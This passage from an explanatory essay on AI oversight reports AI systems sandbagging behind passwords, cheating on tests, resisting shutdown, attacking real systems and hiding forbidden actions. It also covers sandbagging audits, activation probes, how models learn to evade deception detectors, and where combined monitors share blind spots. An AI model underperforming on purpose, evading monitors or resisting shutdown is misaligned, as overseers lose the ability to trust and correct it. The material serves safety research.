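A tool can also produce the right evidence without the auditor understanding it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditing agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty was misleading, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have.

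### Models that underperform on purpose

An auditor in AuditBench gets ten guesses and can be wrong nine times without penalty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) penalized false accusations of sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, though two had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers.

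After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one model correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and it concluded that only Cedar, which was in fact a sandbagger, was fit for release. One of the harmless models was an ordinary small Llama with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected a more capable model, so it found even its normal mistakes suspicious.

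The team had also trained probes to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. These correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. It had some reason for doubt, because the red team had taught one harmless model and the other sandbagger, Oak, to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits raised the probes' scores. The blue team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. The probes also scored Oak no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password.

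In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer from a test and checked how much their scores on that test improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team changed its verdict. The same method would have exposed Oak, but the team ran out of time to apply it to the one test on which Oak underperformed. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin would give 2.5 on average. Harmless models sometimes improved too, by 10 percentage points in one case, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

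Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Features related to errors and hedging were active in the sandbagging models. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model was about refusing unethical requests, and a blue team could easily have mistaken it for a sign of sandbagging.

### What planted flaws can show

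Researchers who plant a flaw in a model can measure how often an audit misses it or reports a flaw that isn't there, but the results depend heavily on how they planted it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours in both. Nobody knows which combination, if any, resembles a flaw that develops during ordinary training.

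Planted flaws could be easier to find than natural ones. Narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, and the auditors know there is something to look for. A model that decided to underperform might also resist the retraining that exposed Cedar. But planted flaws could also be harder to find. A model that decided to underperform might write down its plan, whereas Cedar learned to imitate a weaker model's answers directly, so it could do so without reasoning about underperforming.

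A tool's success in an audit is therefore a reason to try it on real cases, but it does not show how often the tool will work there. Natural language autoencoders have some evidence from both audits and real cases. They also pointed researchers towards the faulty data behind Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian, a flaw that nobody had planted.

### Running a probe during use

A monitor has to work while people are using the model, which makes speed and cost more important than in an audit. A language model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe only has to multiply them by a set of weights and add up the results. At token t, its score is

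p(t) = σ(w · x(t) + b),

where x(t) is the activation, w and b are learned, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system can stop the answer or send it for review. Developers often average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one freak value doesn't cause an alarm.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed to run a probe with that needed for a second model to read the text. A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

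Running the probe inside a live service takes more resources than its arithmetic alone would require. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes software that can run the probe in two ways. The model can wait for each score before producing the next token, which lets the probe stop a harmful answer partway, or the probe can run separately without delaying the model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured how much output falls when users receive each token only after its score has arrived. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared one of the model's four graphics processors reduced output by 4.8%. Moving the probe to a separate, fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

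### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- harmful actions flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- harmless actions flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 1 in 112, are real. Anyone who had to investigate every alarm would soon stop taking them seriously.

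Suppose a second model reads the text of each flagged action, with the same error rates as the probe but independent mistakes. It confirms 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms are real. The second model has to read only about 1% of the actions, but 19 harmful actions are now missed instead of 10.

### Probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Both companies have tested this two-stage arrangement. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with the same model reading the text. Their results informed the probes Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini.

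| Error | Basic linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
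| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The basic probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The improved probe takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It has about the same overall error rate as the text reader at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it is clearly worse at spotting disguised attacks and attacks that build up gradually. Using the probe for most cases and Gemini for the 8% where the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

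Anthropic's system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final decision combines both scores. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to Haiku, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as a single text classifier that read every exchange.

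The refusal rate sets an upper limit on false alarms, but nobody knows how many harmful requests the system missed in real traffic. The best evidence comes from people paid to attack it. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the probe does more than save compute. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with attackers, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. This is some of the clearest evidence that access to activations measurably improves oversight, though the improvement is in detecting harmful requests from users.

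### Monitoring long agent trajectories

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI monitored agents that people were trying to use for cyberattacks. Their probe has a small memory that it updates at every token, so each score can reflect earlier messages. They trained it on about a million labelled pieces of agent trajectories. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless trajectories, it caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model reading the text.

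The comparison favours the probe, because it had specialised training while Kimi K3 had only a prompt. On single requests outside a trajectory, the text readers did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. They also flagged at most 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.56% for the probe. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against the unprotected model, the probe reduced the share of all attempts that would have succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attackers had not been able to adapt to the probe.

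In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) explains why a probe with good test scores may still be useless as an alarm. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in ten steps and about 64% in twenty. Real steps are seldom independent, so the true figure may be lower, but a threshold that works for single answers can still interrupt a large share of harmless long tasks.

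Gao also used a probe to predict whether an agent that had just read malicious instructions planted in a tool result would follow them. The probe ranked harmful runs above harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.92. But with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. For other versions of the monitor, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced nearly 20% on new cases.

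A probe can have a high AUC and still catch no harmful runs when false alarms are limited to 5%. If six of 100 harmless runs score higher than every harmful run, and the other 94 score lower than every harmful run, the AUC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful run also flags those six harmless ones, which exceeds the limit. Gao's test shows that an AUC alone, such as the web-agent study's 0.80, is weak evidence of whether a probe would be usable as an alarm. The test had few harmful cases and used a model with 7 billion weights, so it doesn't show that probes fail on agents in general.

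A probe that scores better than a text reader also doesn't prove that the activations contain something hidden. The model computes them from the text it has read, so in principle they can't provide more information about what it will do than the full text does. Gao writes this as I(Y; A | O) = 0, meaning that once the text O is known, the activation A adds no information about the outcome Y. The probe's advantage is practical, because it uses computation the model has already done, which a separate reader would have to reproduce.

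Developers built these monitors using activations, labelled examples and a threshold, without needing to know a circuit. As a result, an alarm comes without an explanation, and Taylor's team couldn't separate the effect of double negatives from any real sign of deception.

### When models write less, and when they learn to evade

An alternative to a probe is to read the agent's chain of thought, which can reveal plans that its actions don't. This works only if the model writes down its plans and describes them accurately. Lindsey noted that newer models need to write down less. What they do write can also mislead a monitor, as Claude Mythos 5's reasoning did.

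Developers could also use a detector during training, by reducing the model's reward whenever the detector signals deception. In general form, the training would maximise

task score − λ × detector score − β × D,

where D measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, and λ and β set the size of the penalties. The danger is that the model learns to avoid detection instead of becoming honest. In experiments on coding tasks, this happened in two ways. Some models' activations changed so that the detector no longer responded, and other models wrote deceptive answers with justifications that got past it. A sufficiently high β, together with the penalty from the detector, could prevent both.

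Experiments with lie detectors support the same conclusion. Training made models more honest when the detector caught a large share of lies, when β was high, and when the models learned from answers prepared in advance rather than from their own new attempts. Without these conditions, models could learn to evade the detector. A model that learns from its own attempts presumably has more chances to find an answer the detector misses.

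Alfano and colleagues would like to use their probe's scores in training, but they have not tested the probe on models that try to evade monitoring. If a developer trained a model against a probe, a low score from that probe would no longer be good evidence of honesty. The developer would need another detector that was not used in the training.

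## What oversight asks of an explanation, and who thinks partial insight suffices

How much an alarm needs an explanation depends on who receives it. An operator has to stop a harmful action in time, while an investigator has to find the cause of one that has already happened. A developer may have to show that a model lacks some dangerous tendency before releasing it. If an AI system helped reject someone's loan application, that person is owed reasons.

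### What each overseer needs

The operator mainly needs speed and a tolerable rate of false alarms. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An operator can pause an agent that is about to delete a database without knowing why it chose to. Deciding whether to let it continue requires knowing more about the reason, because a misread instruction and deliberate sabotage call for different responses.

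The investigator has to tell such causes apart. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might only be confused, and Nanda expects nobody to respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. But the investigator has to explain only one event and can use any method that tests the suspected cause. Google DeepMind, for example, explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by rewriting the prompt.

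The developer's task is much harder because it concerns everything a model might do. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, lists questions an overseer would like to ask, such as whether a model is exploiting a flaw in its scoring on a particular input or has an objective it wouldn't admit to. A researcher who finds no such objective may have looked in the wrong places. Steinhardt proposes training an AI system on many experiments on the model, so that the system can turn an overseer's questions into testable criteria and produce evidence that people have good reason to trust.

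A clean result can still lower a developer's estimate of the danger. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that an audit detects half of the dangerous models and flags no safe ones. 50 dangerous models pass along with 900 safe ones, so a model that passes has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous instead of 10%. This calculation requires the audit's detection rate, which researchers have measured only for flaws they planted themselves.

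The rejected applicant needs reasons that can be checked and disputed. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would be no use. It would be more helpful to tell the applicant that the bank would have approved the loan at a higher income. But that doesn't show the decision was fair, since the model may also have responded to a proxy for ethnicity. To rule that out, somebody would have to test the model on many applications.

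### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics pointed out that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

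The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the second, tracing, it must be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Tracing in this sense concerns responsibility and is unrelated to tracing a circuit.

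A customer-service agent that bases its decisions on angry language instead of the company's spending limit fails the tracking condition, even if those decisions happen to be correct. Resampling could reveal this failure, but it supports claims about tracking only for the kinds of cases it covers.

Good internal tools also don't guarantee tracing. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the people running the exercises believed the models had no internet access, so nobody in charge understood what the agents could affect. A complete circuit for each of the agents' decisions wouldn't have corrected that.

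### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and some built into regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to consider, but it doesn't require anyone to read activations or find a circuit.

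Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation is often a customer of the developer with no access to the model's activations. It could meet the duty by describing what information the system used, how staff treated its output and which factors were decisive. However, the list of decisive factors may be wrong, and the article sets no test of its faithfulness.

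The Act originally set both articles to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU agreed in 2026, postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its August 2026 date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

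Neither article covers a system merely because it is an agent. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that writes code for a web shop generally would not.

### Inspection before models become very powerful

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for much more than the law does. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), his essay, argues that many of the risks of AI come from people's inability to see how models work. Developers can't predict harmful behaviour that emerges in training, so they struggle to rule it out. Talking to a model is a poor way to find out whether it deceives people, just as police would find few terrorists by asking suspects if they are terrorists. Opacity also makes it hard to prove that a danger exists, which Amodei thinks is one reason the debate over deceptive AI is so polarised.

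Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including dishonesty, power-seeking and weaknesses in safeguards. Developers would scan a model, use training to treat the problems, and scan it again. He thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, although the timeframe he would bet strongly on was five to ten years.

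He didn't want governments to require such scans yet, because nobody knew what a law should require. He preferred rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, together with export controls on chips to give interpretability more time.

Amodei sets high reliability as the standard and describes progress towards it as a matter of degree. The case for urgency is strong, since behavioural tests are weakest when a model recognises them. The 2027 target looks much less secure. In AuditBench, the auditing agents failed about half the time on average, even when the flaws were planted in the way that made them easiest to find. A model can also learn to pass a repeated scan, a weakness that medical scans don't have.

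### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of sparse models, defends the older and larger goal of mechanistic understanding in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, can reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most where two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may be scheming.

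Gao's second argument starts from his expectation that advanced AI will differ greatly from current models. He thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works, by contrast, can't tell when the fix will fail. The forum comment *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that only ambitious work could produce guarantees, such as certainty that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly.

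Gao also rejects the complaint that nobody can measure progress towards full understanding, since researchers can measure how well simulated activations replace a feature's real ones and how faithful a circuit is. He concedes that the strictest measures "give a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers use weaker ones and tighten them as methods improve. As evidence of progress, he compares the indirect-object circuit, which has 26 attention heads, with circuits in sparse models, which explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels.

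The comparison favors the newer work, as Gao partly acknowledges, because OpenAI trained new models to be easy to interpret while the earlier researchers studied the existing GPT-2. Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao suggests aiming next for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, because it might reveal patterns that make the next model easier to interpret. He admits that full understanding may be impossible.

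A commenter on the post asked what "full understanding" could mean, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. If it means being able to answer any particular question given enough time, a perfect answer still requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. If the answer only has to be robust, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious. The commenter had once been more optimistic about robust answers, but saw obstacles in practice, such as backup heads and negative heads.

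### The argument from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) contend that Gao's kind of project starts at the wrong level in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain behaviour by adding up neurons. Large networks likewise contain huge numbers of components with weak, nonlinear connections, and the networks' important properties may be visible only in the whole. They add that people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over the next.

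Hendrycks and Hiscott's most important argument is that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave things out. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They expect a short explanation to omit the unusual cases: "Compression means losing edge cases, which are essential for performance and safety."

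Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, an early method, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's answer. Researchers found in 2020 that randomizing layers of the network barely changed some of these maps, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to have a clear role on one dataset responded to quite different sentences on another. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce spending on mechanistic work and "assume it will not work out".

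The argument about size is convincing against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against an explanation of one decision, which needs to cover only what mattered for that decision. Some compact explanations also do predict unusual cases. The bracket-counting circuit predicted mistakes on long lists, and the account of the Sokoban network led researchers to a change that let it solve larger boards, though both networks are tiny. The Stanford page *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also disputes the field's poor record, citing interpretability work that led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads contributed to the design of newer architectures. Such examples answer the charge that the field has produced nothing useful, but better architectures don't help an overseer.

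Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining how they arise. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. This approach is also less reliable in unusual cases. The web agent's steering direction lost much of its effect when researchers changed the format of a list, and a direction for truth reversed during some conversations.

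### Google DeepMind's turn to usefulness

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind took a position between these two. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring whether its methods help solve them. The team would prompt the model, use a probe or read the chain of thought before trying anything more elaborate.

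Nanda's leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model at first showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user, and subtracted this direction as the model ran. The model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this subtraction. The researchers learned that the original score was misleading without finding the circuit the model used to recognise tests.

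The team's own work on sparse autoencoders was the other reason for the change. Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of 2024, when the team tried to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately. The team learned more once it asked what autoencoders were good for. They were useful for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools were better at detecting or changing a concept researchers could already name. The team now tests its ideas on "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a later goal. One example is auditing a model with a hidden objective.

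A proxy task can mislead researchers because a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie, for example, might score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends regularly asking how a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by a chosen measure of success. A commenter on the team's post made the related argument that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, so researchers who must justify each project by its expected benefit may miss the most important findings. The team accepted that this might be true and that some researchers should keep doing open-ended work, but it thought curiosity-driven projects were already more common than their value justified, because researchers enjoy them.

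In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda disputes a view he once held, that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He considers models too complicated and messy for anyone to guarantee that one isn't deceptive. His team wants to gather enough evidence for or against a specific suspicion about a specific incident. That would serve an investigator well, but it isn't enough for a developer to certify that a danger is absent.

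Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised Nanda's hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, those figures would give an 81% chance of catching a given concept on a given occasion, if the gaps were random. But the gaps may not be random, since sparse autoencoders mostly missed the rare features in the experiment with artificial activations, and a model's reasons for an unusual harmful act may well be rare too.

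### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own shift from full decomposition to nearer-term safety work. Among the reasons Lindsey gives is that models have attacked real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions, so somebody has to investigate the causes and explain them to the public. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" or which part of its context influenced it, and these are natural questions for interpretability.

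Reading models' output may also become less effective at catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's character, because alignment training often changes behaviour only in narrow settings.

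The team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training. It now studies this at several levels of abstraction, which can include circuits, but finding a full set of them is not the main goal. Its reasons concern what safety work needs soon, so they are weak evidence about whether full decomposition could eventually succeed, though they do count against relying on it for the systems now in use. Given Google DeepMind's decision as well, two of the best-equipped teams in the field no longer prioritise complete reverse-engineering.

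### When the cause lies in the unexplained part

The main argument against relying on partial insight is that a harmful cause may lie in the part of the model nobody has explained. A participant in the 2023 forum debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* objected that current work left much of models' performance unexplained. Methods have improved since then, but attribution graphs still leave computation hidden in error terms, as with the disguised request for malware. Training a model against the tools could widen these gaps.

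Defenders of partial methods reply that no single check has to catch every harmful plan. If a probe, a review of the chain of thought and a test with edited prompts each catch most harmful plans, few should get past all three, unless the checks tend to miss the same ones.

Suppose that each check misses 20% of harmful plans and that overseers respond if any check raises an alarm. If the checks fail independently, the share of plans that all n checks miss is

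0.2ⁿ.

Now suppose that 10% of harmful plans defeat every check for the same reason, perhaps because the model doesn't represent them as harmful. A check that misses 20% overall must then miss one in nine of the other plans, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The share that all n checks miss becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, independent failures | Missed by all, shared blind spot |
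|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

If the checks share a blind spot, adding more can never bring the combined miss rate below 10%. Someone who tested each check separately would find a 20% miss rate in both cases and couldn't tell which column applied. Extra checks also add false alarms. If three checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions and their mistakes don't overlap, together they flag 3%.

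There is some evidence that internal and external checks fail in different cases, since Anthropic stopped more attacks by combining a probe with a text classifier than by combining two text classifiers. But those attacks came from people, and several checks could fail at once when the agent itself misbehaves, because its written reasoning, answers to follow-up questions and activations all come from the same model. If Claude Mythos 5 had really persuaded itself that its targets were simulated, a probe for deception might have found nothing.

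A remaining risk of 10% might be acceptable to an operator whose agent can only make changes that people can undo. A developer who has to certify that a model won't help cause a catastrophe couldn't accept that risk, and would need either a much stronger argument about the model's internals or limits on what the model can do. Researchers could estimate how much the tools' misses overlap by running several tools on the same planted flaws and counting the flaws that every tool misses, although the overlap might be greater for natural flaws.
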